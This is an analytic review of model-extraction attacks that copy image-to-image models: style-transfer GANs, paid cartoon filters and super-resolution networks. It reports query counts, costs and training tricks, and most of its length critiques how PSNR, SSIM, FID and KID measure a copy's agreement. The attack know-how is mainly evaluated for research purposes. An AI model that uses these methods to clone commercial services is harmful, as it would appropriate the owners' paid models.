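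Suppose a model has a single weight and its loss has two valleys. The loss is $100w^2$ in the narrow valley and $0.1 + v^2$ in the wide one, where $w$ and $v$ are the distances from the bottom of each. Ordinary training favors the narrow valley because the loss there can reach 0. Mi and colleagues used $\rho = 0.05$ for style transfer. The highest loss within that distance of the bottom is 0.25 in the narrow valley and 0.1025 in the wide one, so SAM favors the wide valley.

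This could help with domain shift because the same weights have slightly different losses on the attacker's and the victim's photos. If switching collections moves both valleys sideways by 0.05, the loss is 0.25 for the solution in the narrow valley but only 0.1025 for the one in the wide valley.

Finding the exact worst change would take too long in a network with millions of weights, so SAM approximates it:

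$$\epsilon(w) = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\nabla L\big(w_t+\epsilon(w_t)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Dividing it by its length and multiplying by $\rho$ gives a step of length $\rho$ in that direction. SAM calculates a second gradient at the end of this uphill step, then returns to the original weights $w_t$ and uses that gradient to move downhill. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the move at training step $t$.

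Mi and colleagues apply this procedure separately to each generator and each discriminator. Every update requires two gradient calculations, which roughly doubles the computation. When they plotted the loss around the trained weights for the horse task, the surface was flatter with SAM than without it.

### Results on zebras and Van Gogh paintings

Mi and colleagues compared their method with their own run of Szyller and colleagues' attack. The surrogates were Pix2Pix models, and the second victim was a CycleGAN that turns photos into Van Gogh paintings. The table gives FIDs, including those from tests with about twice as many queries and from tests with only one of the two changes.

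| Task | Model | Queries | To real style | To victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra | Victim | | 63.08 | |
| | Earlier method | 2,623 | 115.09 | 75.65 |
| | Earlier method | 5,372 | 86.88 | 59.96 |
| | Wavelet penalty only | 2,623 | 100.69 | 68.01 |
| | SAM only | 2,623 | 104.04 | 70.72 |
| | Both changes | 2,623 | 82.63 | 57.87 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | Victim | | 109.78 | |
| | Earlier method | 2,000 | 112.31 | 59.83 |
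| | Earlier method | 4,000 | 120.55 | 64.27 |
| | Both changes | 2,000 | 110.00 | 59.09 |

For zebras, the improvement is large on both goals. The new method adds proper stripes to the horses more reliably than the earlier one, which often failed. Each change helped on its own, but together they improved task quality by 32.46 points, more than the 25.45-point sum of their separate gains, so they seem to reinforce each other. The best surrogate was still almost 20 points further from real zebras than its victim.

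The Van Gogh results give little support for the new method. The earlier surrogate was already within 3 points of its victim on task quality, so it had almost no room to improve, and agreement improved by less than 1 point. The KID scores for agreement (multiplied by 100) improved from 1.70 to 1.45, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. Mi and colleagues tested the two changes separately only on zebras.

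With the earlier method, doubling the number of queries made the Van Gogh surrogate worse on both goals, which fits Mi and colleagues' argument that more queries don't help when many of the answers are bad. For zebras, however, it improved task quality 87% as much as the new method did. The extra 2,749 queries would have cost at most about $250 at the prices Mi and colleagues found, so an attacker could have bought most of the new method's improvement in zebra task quality instead of changing the training.

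The small query sets also help explain why the earlier method looks so much weaker here than in Szyller and colleagues' study. Mi and colleagues gave it 2,000 to 2,623 queries in the main comparison. Szyller and colleagues used 14,034 for Monet, and even their smallest sample had about 3,500.

The horse-to-zebra victim model is weak by current standards. CycleGAN-Turbo, a newer translator based on a diffusion model, has a published FID of 41.0 on this task. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) reports 49.0 for a version retrained on a consumer graphics card. The scores may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that training on the public horse and zebra photos could now produce better zebra images than copying this victim.

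### Copies of commercial cartoon filters

Mi and colleagues also copied three filters from paid services. Two, from the company Imglarger, turn faces into 2D or 3D cartoons. The third, from Baidu AI Cloud, turns landscapes into cartoons. The researchers queried each filter with 2,000 public photos. At the prices they list, that many images would cost $180 from Imglarger and between $13 and $123 from Baidu.

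The scores below measure only agreement, on photos that the researchers had kept out of training. The KIDs are multiplied by 100.

| Filter | FID, earlier method | FID, new method | KID, earlier method | KID, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to 2D cartoon | 63.20 | 59.61 | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| Face to 3D cartoon | 60.89 | 51.67 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| Landscape to cartoon | 68.55 | 64.65 | 1.47 | 1.21 |

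The new method did better each time, but the gain is clear only for the 3D filter. The KID differences for the other two are at most about twice the reported uncertainty.

Mi and colleagues conclude that such services are extremely vulnerable. In their sample pictures, the surrogates produce cartoons much like the services' own. The scores are harder to interpret because, without a score for the unprocessed photos to compare against, readers can't tell how much of the filter's effect the surrogate had learned.

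The new method's wavelet penalty measures how much the surrogate's cartoon of a face differs from the service's cartoon of the same face. Mi and colleagues used it only in training, but calculating it on the test faces would have shown whether the surrogate matched the service picture by picture, at least in fine detail.

The surrogate for the two face filters was a CycleGAN, whose standard loss doesn't use matched pairs. If Mi and colleagues left that loss unchanged, only the wavelet penalty linked each photo to the service's output during training. The better scores on faces might then come partly from using the pairs at all, rather than from any effect on domain shift.

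### Copies that start from a trained diffusion model

The surrogates in these studies learned to make pictures from the victim's answers alone. Newer imitations often start as an openly available diffusion model that can already draw in many styles and is then trained further on the victim's answers, which can take far fewer examples. *Ghibli Studio Control Image Generation with EasyControl*, an online demo, uses a model trained on 100 photos of faces, each paired with a version that OpenAI's GPT-4o had redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The demo page gives no scores for agreement or task quality. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the same approach for text-to-image models, where an attacker fine-tunes a public model on a closed model's pictures to copy its style.

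Song, Liu and Shou (2025), in *OmniConsistency*, used GPT-4o's outputs on a larger scale. They wanted to teach an open diffusion model only one thing GPT-4o did well, which was changing a photo's style while keeping its people and layout intact. They collected more than 5,000 pairs of original and redrawn images in 22 styles. Human reviewers then removed pairs with errors such as a changed pose, the wrong age or skin tone, or distorted details, leaving 2,600.

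This hand filtering could have shown how much the failed zebras mattered. It should improve the new model's task quality but reduce its agreement with GPT-4o on inputs that GPT-4o gets wrong, because the new model no longer learns from those mistakes.

Song and colleagues compared their model with GPT-4o on 100 difficult images. Their model's pictures stayed closer to the original photos, with a distance of 0.278 against GPT-4o's 0.317 on DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look. This is evidence about preserving the content, which is only one part of the task. Song and colleagues didn't measure how closely the two models' pictures of the same photo matched each other. Shoji and Nakamura did measure agreement for copied diffusion models, but their generators take no input photo. How faithfully an attacker can copy a diffusion-based translator picture by picture therefore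 remains an open question.

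## How close do copies of super-resolution models come?

A copied super-resolution model looks easier to judge than a copied style-transfer model, because anyone who makes the inputs by shrinking sharp photos can use those photos as the right answers. Paired scores such as PSNR can then measure both the copy's agreement with the original model and its quality on the task.

Three studies that report agreement in PSNR all describe the copying as a success, but their scores range from about 20 dB to 48 dB. The typical pixel error therefore ranges from 24 brightness steps out of 255 to less than one.

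### Copies trained on thousands of answers

Szyller and colleagues copied an SRGAN that they had trained on 800 photos from the DIV2K collection. They queried it with 2,650 photos from another collection, each shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, and trained an SRResNet on the outputs. SRResNet has the same generator design as SRGAN but no discriminator. Ledig and colleagues originally trained SRResNet only to minimize squared pixel error.

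Mi and colleagues copied Real-ESRGAN, a public model trained on photos. They queried it with 2,000 images from anime films and tested the surrogate, a CycleGAN, on 200 others from the same collection. Adding the wavelet penalty and sharpness-aware training to the earlier method raised agreement from 27.89 dB to 29.73 dB. This is a gain of 1.84 dB, although the text of the paper gives 2.16 dB.

Their LPIPS results are harder to use, because the main paper and its supplement give different values for the same method at the same number of queries:

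| Training method | Queries | Agreement, PSNR | Agreement, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 2,000 | 27.89 dB | 0.156 |
| Earlier method | 4,000 | 28.56 dB | 0.080 |
| New method, main paper | 2,000 | 29.73 dB | 0.141 |
| New method, supplement | 2,000 | 29.88 dB | 0.077 |

The two PSNR values are close, but one LPIPS value is almost twice the other. If the supplement is right, the new method slightly beats the earlier one with twice as many queries. If the main paper is right, the new method is clearly worse on LPIPS but still better on PSNR.

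The surrogate does the task much worse than its victim on either set of figures. Real-ESRGAN scored 34.56 dB against the true images, which is a typical error of about 5 brightness steps. The surrogate scored 29.73 dB in the main paper, an error of about 8 steps.

### Copies trained on one answer

Spingarn and Michaeli used a single enlarged image for each copy, relying on the many small patches it contains. The next table gives the agreement, in dB, between the victim and surrogates that share its architecture, tested on DIV2K photos. The last two columns are for blind restoration, where the model isn't given information about how the photos were shrunk.

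| Victim | Known shrinking, 128 × 128 example | Known shrinking, 512 × 512 example | Blind, 128 × 128 example | Blind, 512 × 512 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 34.98 | 41.58 | 27.18 | 41.14 |
| EDSR | 36.50 | 48.47 | 32.12 | 41.05 |
| SwinIR | 35.16 | 48.15 | 25.58 | 39.39 |
| SRGAN | 33.56 | 38.10 | 27.95 | 33.95 |

SRGAN is the only one of the four original models trained against a discriminator, and it was the hardest to copy with the larger example. It was also harder to copy with a different architecture. A surrogate based on EDSR, a close relative of SRResNet, reached 32.86 dB with one 320 by 480 example, while an SRGAN surrogate reached 37.05 dB on the same collection of photos.

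On real low-quality images, the copy's agreement with SRGAN was only 22.38 dB with one 128 by 128 example. It rose to 26.57 dB with ten examples and 32.54 dB with twenty, and passed 38 dB only when Spingarn and Michaeli used the whole collection except a few test images.

### Three meanings of success

Here is how the three studies compare with Spingarn and Michaeli's threshold for success, 34.15 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 5 brightness steps. The errors are approximate because an average of decibels doesn't convert exactly into an average error.

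| Study | Victim | Surrogate | Images from victim | Test images | Agreement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szyller and colleagues | SRGAN | SRResNet | 2,650 | DIV2K | 24.74 dB | 15 |
| Szyller and colleagues | SRGAN | SRResNet | 2,650 | mixed benchmark | 20.64 dB | 24 |
| Mi and colleagues | Real-ESRGAN | CycleGAN | 2,000 | anime | 29.73 dB | 8 |
| Spingarn and Michaeli | SRGAN | EDSR | 1 | BSD100 | 32.86 dB | 6 |
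| Spingarn and Michaeli | SRGAN | SRGAN | 1 | DIV2K | 38.10 dB | 3 |

Only the last copy is within the 5-step limit. Szyller and colleagues called their attack effective because the surrogate's scores were similar to the victim's. Mi and colleagues judged theirs by whether it beat the earlier method and produced clearer pictures than ordinary enlargement. Neither group aimed for a fixed pixel error, and the 5-step limit is a choice that isn't based on any test of human perception.

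The victims and test images also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. Anime has large areas of flat color, where almost any enlargement is nearly right. In Spingarn and Michaeli's tests, a copy of SwinIR made from one 128 by 128 example scored 35.16 dB on DIV2K but 24.44 dB on Urban100, a collection of building photos. Those scores correspond to typical errors of 4 and 15 steps, even though the attack and the victim architecture were the same.

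### What ordinary enlargement would score

A surrogate should at least agree with its victim better than bicubic interpolation does, a standard way to enlarge an image without a neural network by filling in new pixels smoothly from their neighbors. Bicubic interpolation preserves broad shapes and colors, so its output will resemble that of any decent super-resolution model. Neither Szyller and colleagues nor Mi and colleagues report how well bicubic interpolation agrees with their victim models.

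Results from Ledig and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how closely bicubic interpolation matches SRGAN. On BSD100, a set of 100 photos, the typical error against the true photos was about 13 brightness steps for bicubic interpolation and 14 for SRGAN. By the triangle inequality, the two enlargements differ by at most about 27 steps, so their agreement is at least 19.5 dB. If their errors were unrelated, the agreement would be about 22.5 dB. It is probably higher, since both enlargements miss some of the same detail.

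On a mixed benchmark that includes BSD100, Szyller and colleagues' surrogate agreed with the original model at 20.64 dB. That score alone is no evidence that the surrogate learned anything beyond plain enlargement.

The surrogate's task quality on the benchmark, 18.13 dB, is even stranger. Ledig and colleagues got between 24.64 and 26.26 dB on three of the benchmark's four collections just by repeating each pixel, the crudest way to enlarge an image. They measured only brightness, trimmed the image borders, and didn't test the fourth collection, Urban100. Those differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not 6 dB or more.

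### A surrogate that wins on one score and loses on the other

The full results from Szyller and colleagues contain a contradiction:

| Test images | Score | Victim to true photo | Surrogate to victim | Surrogate to true photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIV2K | PSNR | 24.67 dB | 24.74 dB | 23.24 dB |
| DIV2K | SSIM | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mixed benchmark | PSNR | 22.59 dB | 20.64 dB | 18.13 dB |
| Mixed benchmark | SSIM | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

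On DIV2K, the surrogate scores higher than its victim on SSIM but lower on PSNR. Szyller and colleagues summarize the SSIM results as differences of 0.06 to 0.08, without mentioning that the surrogate is better in the 0.06 case and the victim is better in the 0.08 case.

Chance may be part of the explanation. The surrogate's lead of 0.06 in SSIM is smaller than the reported standard deviation of 0.10, and its deficit of 1.43 dB in PSNR is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.77 dB. Its SSIM of 0.80 also looks unusually high next to the 0.61 that surrogates averaged with three quarters of the queries.

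Smoothing alone doesn't explain the contradiction. An SRResNet tends to produce smoother pictures than an SRGAN, but when Ledig and colleagues trained the two on real photos, the SRResNet scored higher on both PSNR and SSIM.

A shift in overall brightness or color could produce the observed pattern, because it lowers PSNR a lot and SSIM very little. For example, if the victim adds false texture with a typical error of 15 steps to a patch with mean brightness 100 and standard deviation 20, its PSNR is 24.6 dB and its SSIM is about 0.79. If the surrogate's false texture has an error of only 9 steps, but the whole patch is 15 steps too bright, the total error is $\sqrt{9^2+15^2}\approx 17.5$ steps. The surrogate's PSNR is then lower than the victim's, at 23.3 dB, but its SSIM is higher, at about 0.90.

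The benchmark results also fit this explanation. Agreement with the victim is about the same on the benchmarks as on DIV2K when measured by SSIM, but 4 dB lower when measured by PSNR. Szyller and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. Correcting each picture's average color before computing PSNR would be a simple way to test the explanation.

### Why a blurry copy can score well

Even without such a fault, PSNR and SSIM can give higher scores to less realistic images. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that a restoration model generally can't have both the lowest possible distortion and the highest possible perceptual quality. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and the true one. Perceptual quality is how much the restored images look like real photos, whether or not they match the true ones.

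They define realism through a guessing game. An observer sees one image, which is equally likely to be real or restored, and has to say which. The best possible observer is right with probability

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

where $p_X$ is the distribution of real images and $p_{\hat X}$ that of restored ones. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical, which leaves the observer guessing, and 1 if they never overlap.

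Suppose that, given the shrunken input, a pixel's true value is equally likely to be 100 or 140. A model that outputs 120 is always wrong by 20, so its mean squared error is 400, the lowest possible. But real photos never have 120 there, so the observer can always spot the restored image. If a model instead outputs 100 or 140 at random, the observer can't tell its images from real photos. It is wrong by 40 half the time, which doubles the mean squared error to 800 and lowers the PSNR by 3 dB.

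Blau and Michaeli show that 3 dB is the most that perfect realism ever has to cost. They also describe the choices in between with a function

$$P(D) = \min\, d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to average distortion} \le D$$

which gives the best realism available at each level of distortion, with $d$ some measure of the distance between distributions. For most common choices of $d$, the curve is convex and never rises as $D$ grows. Near the most accurate models, a small further gain in accuracy therefore costs a lot of realism. The result holds for any measure of distortion, including SSIM and comparisons of network features like those in LPIPS, although the tradeoff tends to be milder for measures that capture the content of an image.

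Ledig and colleagues had already seen the effect when 26 people rated enlarged BSD100 photos from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent):

| Image | PSNR | SSIM | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pixels | 25.02 dB | 0.661 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 25.94 dB | 0.694 | 1.47 |
| SRResNet | 27.58 dB | 0.762 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 dB | 0.669 | 3.56 |
| Original photo | infinite | 1 | 4.46 |

SRGAN has a lower PSNR and SSIM than bicubic interpolation, yet its rating is more than twice as high.

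Szyller and colleagues used these designs for their surrogate and victim. A surrogate could therefore score higher than its victim against the true photos because it produced a smooth average instead of copying the sharp texture that makes SRGAN worth paying for.

Agreement is different in principle because SRGAN always returns the same picture for the same input. A perfect copy would therefore match it exactly and look just as realistic. But the two-value example still applies to a surrogate that hasn't learned where SRGAN puts its texture. Answering 120 gives an agreement of 22.1 dB, while guessing between 100 and 140 gives 19.1 dB. Until the surrogate can predict the texture, blurring it gives a higher PSNR.

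### How well the scores match human judgment

Szyller and colleagues argue that they didn't need a user study for super-resolution because the true photos are available, which makes PSNR and SSIM sufficient. But having the true photos doesn't determine how to weigh the differences between them and the outputs. A copy with an error of one brightness step is good by any reasonable measure. Their surrogate scored 20 to 25 dB, where the errors are large enough that the choice of measure can change whether the copy is judged good.

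Newer super-resolution models have made the problem worse. *DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 14,000 images enlarged by ten diffusion-based models and four others. At least 13 people judged the appearance of each image without seeing the original. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) studies faithfulness instead. In that study, 200 people saw the original photos next to 540 enlargements from six generative models and judged how much of the content was invented or altered, ignoring differences in sharpness or noise alone.

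The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the human ratings. A value of 1 means that the score and the human ratings rank the images in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The ranges for LPIPS cover two versions of the score.

| Score | Appearance, other models | Appearance, diffusion models | Invented or altered content |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.630 | 0.257 | 0.162 |
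| SSIM | 0.597 | 0.271 | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | 0.723–0.763 | 0.282–0.300 | 0.083 |

For older kinds of model, LPIPS matches people's opinions of how images look fairly well, and PSNR somewhat less well. For diffusion models, all three scores are poor guides. This may be partly because the comparisons are between different scenes, and PSNR depends on how much fine detail a photo contains as well as on how good its enlargement looks. Scores calculated from the enlarged image alone, without the true photo, don't solve the problem either. The best standard score of this kind had a correlation of 0.431 with people's opinions for diffusion models. For Real-ESRGAN, the victim that Mi and colleagues copied, PSNR had a correlation of 0.500.

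The low values in the last column are more surprising, because paired scores are meant to detect departures from the original. In one example from Ryou and colleagues, PSNR is higher for an enlargement that turns a building into a rock formation than for a more faithful one. A slight shift in every pixel can lower PSNR more than a change in what the picture shows.

LPIPS isn't a reliable substitute for human raters either. *GigaBench* (2026), a benchmark of extremely large images, compared four families of methods. LPIPS ranked them in the same order as PSNR, but people put a different family first. In the *ICME 2025 Grand Challenge on Video Super-Resolution for Video Conferencing* (2025), PSNR and SSIM correlated very weakly with human ratings on two of the three tracks. LPIPS did better, but not well enough for the organizers to rank models without human raters. PSNR and SSIM followed the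 ratings closely on the third track, which consisted of screen content, where preserving text matters most.

Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting two scores together, one that compares the output with the true image and one that measures its realism without a reference. For a copied model, the two scores could reveal a surrogate whose higher PSNR comes from blurring, but they wouldn't show whether the surrogate adds the same details as its victim.

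Ryou and colleagues' method comes closer to testing that. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, writes questions and answers about the original photo and about the enlargement. The method then measures how much less likely each answer becomes when the model looks at the other image. The score had a correlation of 0.618 with people's ratings of invented or altered content. A tester could compare the surrogate's enlargement with the victim's instead of with the original photo, and the score would then measure whether the surrogate had added, lost or changed content.

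## When do FID and KID misjudge a copy?

Nearly all the published agreement scores for copied GANs and style-transfer models are FIDs or KIDs. Both can make a bad copy look good or a good one look bad, for several unrelated reasons, but most of the remedies take little effort.

### The right pictures for the wrong people

Suppose a victim model turns four selfies into anime portraits, and we measure only hair brightness. One surrogate produces the same four portraits but returns each for the wrong selfie. Another returns the right portrait for every selfie, but with the hair 5 brightness steps too light.

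| Selfie | Victim | Shuffled surrogate | Light-haired surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Ben | 80 | 120 | 85 |
| Carla | 120 | 160 | 125 |
| David | 160 | 40 | 165 |

The shuffled portraits have the same mean and variance as the victim's, so their FID is 0. The light-haired portraits have the same variance but a mean that is 5 higher, which gives an FID of 25. Yet for a given selfie, the shuffled surrogate is typically off by 69 steps and the light-haired one by only 5. KID has the same fault because it averages similarities over all combinations of images, regardless of order.

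Mi and colleagues define agreement by comparing outputs for the same input. The shuffled surrogate would fail by that definition but pass the FID and KID tests they used for style transfer.

The remedy needs no new queries and almost no computing time. To calculate FID, a tester has already turned every image into Inception features. The same features give a paired score:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert \phi(F_A(x_i)) - \phi(F_V(x_i)) \big\rVert^2$$

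Here $\phi$ stands for the features, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the test photos. In the example, this is 4,800 for the shuffled surrogate and 25 for the light-haired one.

FID can't exceed this paired score, apart from a factor of $n/(n-1)$ that depends on how the software computes the covariance. Pairing the images by input is one way to match the two sets of features, and FID is never larger than the lowest score any matching can give. A high agreement FID therefore proves that the two models return different images for the same photos, but a low one doesn't show whether they do.

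For noise-to-image GANs the fault is harmless, as long as nobody expects the copy to return a particular picture for a particular latent code.

### Why small test sets raise FID

FID depends partly on the covariance matrix of 2,048 image features. When that matrix is estimated from 100 test images, its rank is at most 99, so the images vary along at most 99 independent directions in feature space. The estimated spread in the other directions, of which there are at least 1,949, is zero. Another 100 images from the same source will vary along different directions, and this raises the FID even though the source is the same.

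The effect appears even with two features. Suppose images are equally likely to fall at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. One test set happens to contain $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the other $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Both means are zero, but one set varies only in the first feature and the other only in the second. The product of the covariance matrices is zero, so the FID is $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$, although the true value is 0.

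Errors like this don't cancel out over many tests. FID can't be negative, so when the true value is 0, chance can only raise the estimate. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proves that no formula for estimating FID from samples is right on average for all distributions.

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compares real photos with other real photos from the same collection, so the true FID is 0 in every row.

| Collection | Images in each set | FID |
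|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 512 | 58.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 1.99 |

The two CIFAR-10 scores follow a simple rule that Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived and tested on GANs. With $N$ images,

$$\text{FID}_N \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited images. If the true value is 0, multiplying the score by the number of images should always give about the same $K$. For CIFAR-10 the products are 48,600 and 49,750.

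Two models tested on the same number of images can have differently inflated scores, because $K$ depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of identical design, and which one had the better FID depended on the number of images. They recommend calculating FID at several sample sizes, fitting a straight line against $1/N$, and reading off the value where $1/N$ is zero. They used 15 sample sizes of at least 5,000 images, drawn from a pool of 50,000, and accurately predicted the FID for 100,000 images.

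Someone testing a copy can generate the surrogate's images for free but may have to pay for the victim's. At the prices Mi and colleagues found, 50,000 outputs from an image-translation service would cost between $320 and $4,500.

Hu and Pang used 50,000 generated images, so their scores are much less inflated than those in the style-transfer studies. Even so, sampling may account for a good part of the FID of 1.02 between their PGGAN face generator and its PGGAN copy. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, two sets of 25,000 real celebrity faces had an FID of 2.25. By the $1/N$ rule, that would be about 1.1 with 50,000 images in each set. Those images were drawn with replacement, which adds some inflation, and had a different size and crop, so the equivalent figure for Hu and Pang's faces is probably lower.

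### What 100 selfies can show

The anime surrogate that Szyller and colleagues trained had a far worse agreement score on 100 selfies from the victim's own test set than on the 13,233 benchmark faces. The table gives the FIDs for both sets of photos:

| Comparison | 100 selfies | 13,233 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate to victim | 106.63 | 19.67 |
| Victim to real anime | 69.02 | 56.06 |
| Surrogate to real anime | 108.68 | 69.42 |

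Sampling error probably explains much of a score above 100 from so few images. But it can't explain all of it if both models processed the same selfies, because a perfect copy would then have returned the same 100 portraits and scored exactly 0. FID can't exceed the average squared distance between the two models' portraits of the same selfie, so that average must have been at least about 106.

The score of 19.67 doesn't show that the surrogate did better on the benchmark faces than on the selfies. Differences between individual portraits tend to average out over 13,233 faces, so they affect the mean and covariance less. The two models' portraits of a given person could have differed just as much on the benchmark as on the selfies.

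The other possible cause is domain shift. The surrogate learned from photos of celebrities, which may resemble the benchmark faces more than they resemble selfies. The comparison with real anime gives some support to this, because moving from the benchmark faces to the selfies raised the victim's FID by 13 points and the surrogate's by 39. If the small sample inflated both scores equally, the extra 26 points came from the surrogate performing worse on selfies. But the inflation differs between models, so some of those points could be due to the small sample.

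The victim's rise of only 13 points also doesn't show that sample size has little effect here. If both columns used the 100 faces in the victim's test set as their real anime images, that small reference set inflated every score against real anime, and comparing the columns would hide most of the effect of sample size.

Szyller and colleagues could separate the two causes without new queries or training by repeatedly drawing 100 of the 13,233 benchmark faces at random and calculating the agreement FID for each draw. If the results were close to 107, the sample size would explain the high score. If they were closer to 40, the selfies must have been harder for the surrogate.

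The commercial tests by Mi and colleagues have the same weakness. With 200 faces and 150 landscapes, the covariance matrices have ranks of at most 199 and 149. Their best landscape copy scored 64.65 and their best copy of the 3D face filter scored 51.67, but the landscape test used fewer photos, which could account for some of the gap. Testing on 5,000 faces would have cost $450 at that filter's price, more than twice the $180 cost of the training images.

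### KID on small sets

KID avoids FID's upward bias because it only averages similarities between pairs of images, and the average of a random sample doesn't consistently overestimate or underestimate the true average. FID estimates two covariance matrices and then takes the square root of their product, which turns random errors in the matrices into a consistent error in the score.

*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) notes that distances like KID are too high on small samples when the calculation includes each image's similarity to itself. The standard KID formula leaves out these self-comparisons.

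In an agreement test, however, the standard formula can err in the opposite direction. It assumes that the two sets are independent samples, but the victim and surrogate usually process the same photos. The comparison between the sets then includes each surrogate image's similarity to its own counterpart, which is unusually high. For a perfect copy tested on $n$ photos,

$$\text{KID} = -\frac{2}{n}\big(\bar k_{\text{same}} - \bar k_{\text{different}}\big)$$

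where $\bar k_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity of an image to itself and $\bar k_{\text{different}}$ the average similarity of two different images. Suppose four portraits have a single feature, with values of −1, −1, 1 and 1. An image's similarity to itself is 8, and the average for different images is 2.67, so a perfect copy gets a KID of −2.67.

The effect is small with thousands of photos but may matter with 150 or 200. If Mi and colleagues used the standard formula on matching photos, their agreement KIDs are somewhat too low. Leaving the matched pairs out of the comparison between the sets and averaging over the remaining $n(n-1)$ pairs fixes this, so a perfect copy scores 0.

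A score can be right on average but still vary too much to reveal a real difference. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) tested this in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*. They altered one of two independent samples, each containing 780 sets of features, and checked whether a statistical test detected the change.

A permutation test mixes the two samples, divides them at random into two groups many times, and calculates the score for each division. If the score for the original samples is higher than about 95% of the scores for the random divisions, the test detects a difference.

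The next table shows how many of 20 runs detected each change in Inception features of photos. It compares KID's kernel with a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity decreases with the distance between two images, and with MMDAgg, a test that combines many kernels.

| Change | KID's kernel | Gaussian kernel | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the average | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Move every image 10% closer to the average | 4 | 20 | not tested |
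| Rotate the features around the average | 3 | 3 | 20 |

The rotation changes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together, but not their means or the total variance. Even with 20,000 images in each sample, KID's kernel detected a rotation in only two of five runs.

Missing the second change matters more for copied models, because moving every image toward the average is a simple form of lost variety. KID's kernel was also the only one that failed to detect images moving toward the center of their own group. A surrogate that produced all the usual types of church, but with too little variety within each type, could therefore have a KID close to its victim's. KID showed a similar weakness in Chen's tests with 100 images and 100 features, where it detected a loss of spread less than a quarter of the time, even when the spread had shrunk by 25%.

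KID compares mean squares as well as means, so it would detect any change in spread given unlimited images. With 780 images, random variation in the score usually hides the change.

MMDAgg needs no extra images but takes about 16 times as long to compute as a single kernel. It can also miss changes to the images. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski deleted half of one group of images, choosing the group whose removal moved the average least, and every test they tried, including MMDAgg and FID, usually failed to detect the deletion.

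Counting images by type, as Hu and Pang did with their 30 groups of faces, finds such a loss more directly. If a type falls from 10% to 5% of 780 images, the count drops from 78 to 39, and that difference is nearly four times its expected random variation. Counting can't reveal a loss in a type that has no group of its own.

### Differences that the features hide

FID depends only on the mean and covariance of the features. Suppose one feature measures how strongly a picture is striped. The victim leaves the horse unstriped in half its pictures, with a value of 0, and stripes it properly in the other half, with a value of 2. The surrogate gives 80% of its horses faint stripes, with a value of 0.5, and the other 20% very heavy ones, with a value of 3. Both models have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the FID is 0. KID also compares the mean cubes, which are 4 and 5.5, so the KID is $1.5^2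 = 2.25$.

Real Inception features are far from normally distributed. They can't be negative, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* reports that about 2% of them are exactly zero.

Chen showed that images that look like noise can get a better (lower) FID than real photos. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels to match the mean and covariance of their features to those of a set of ImageNet photos. The images still looked like noise, but their FID from the photos was 24.7, while other real ImageNet photos scored 58.6. The small sample contributed to this result, because real photos differ from the reference set by chance, whereas the noise images had been fitted to that particular set.

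Ordinary surrogates don't train on Inception statistics, so a copy is unlikely to go wrong in this way. Repeatedly choosing models by their FID, as Hu and Pang did with the saved versions of each surrogate, is a much weaker form of the same fitting. This hardly matters with 50,000 images, where Chong and Forsyth found that FIDs typically varied by only about 0.05 between batches. With 200 images, luck could have much more influence on the lowest of many scores. A tester can avoid this by using one set of victim outputs to choose the surrogate and another to score it, which requires a second set of queries.

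The Inception network is another weak point because it was trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photos, not to judge cartoons or Van Gogh paintings. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a tester can lower FID without improving the pictures by selecting generated images whose ImageNet categories match those of the real ones. That year, Stein and colleagues recommended instead using features from DINOv2, a network trained without category labels. In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which combines a Gaussian kernel with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

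Changing the features doesn't fix FID's reliance on means and covariances. Chen reproduced the misleading FID ranking in features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, by constructing sets with matching means and covariances. Scores from newer features also can't be compared with published FIDs, so a tester who switches has to rescore the victim and any earlier surrogates.

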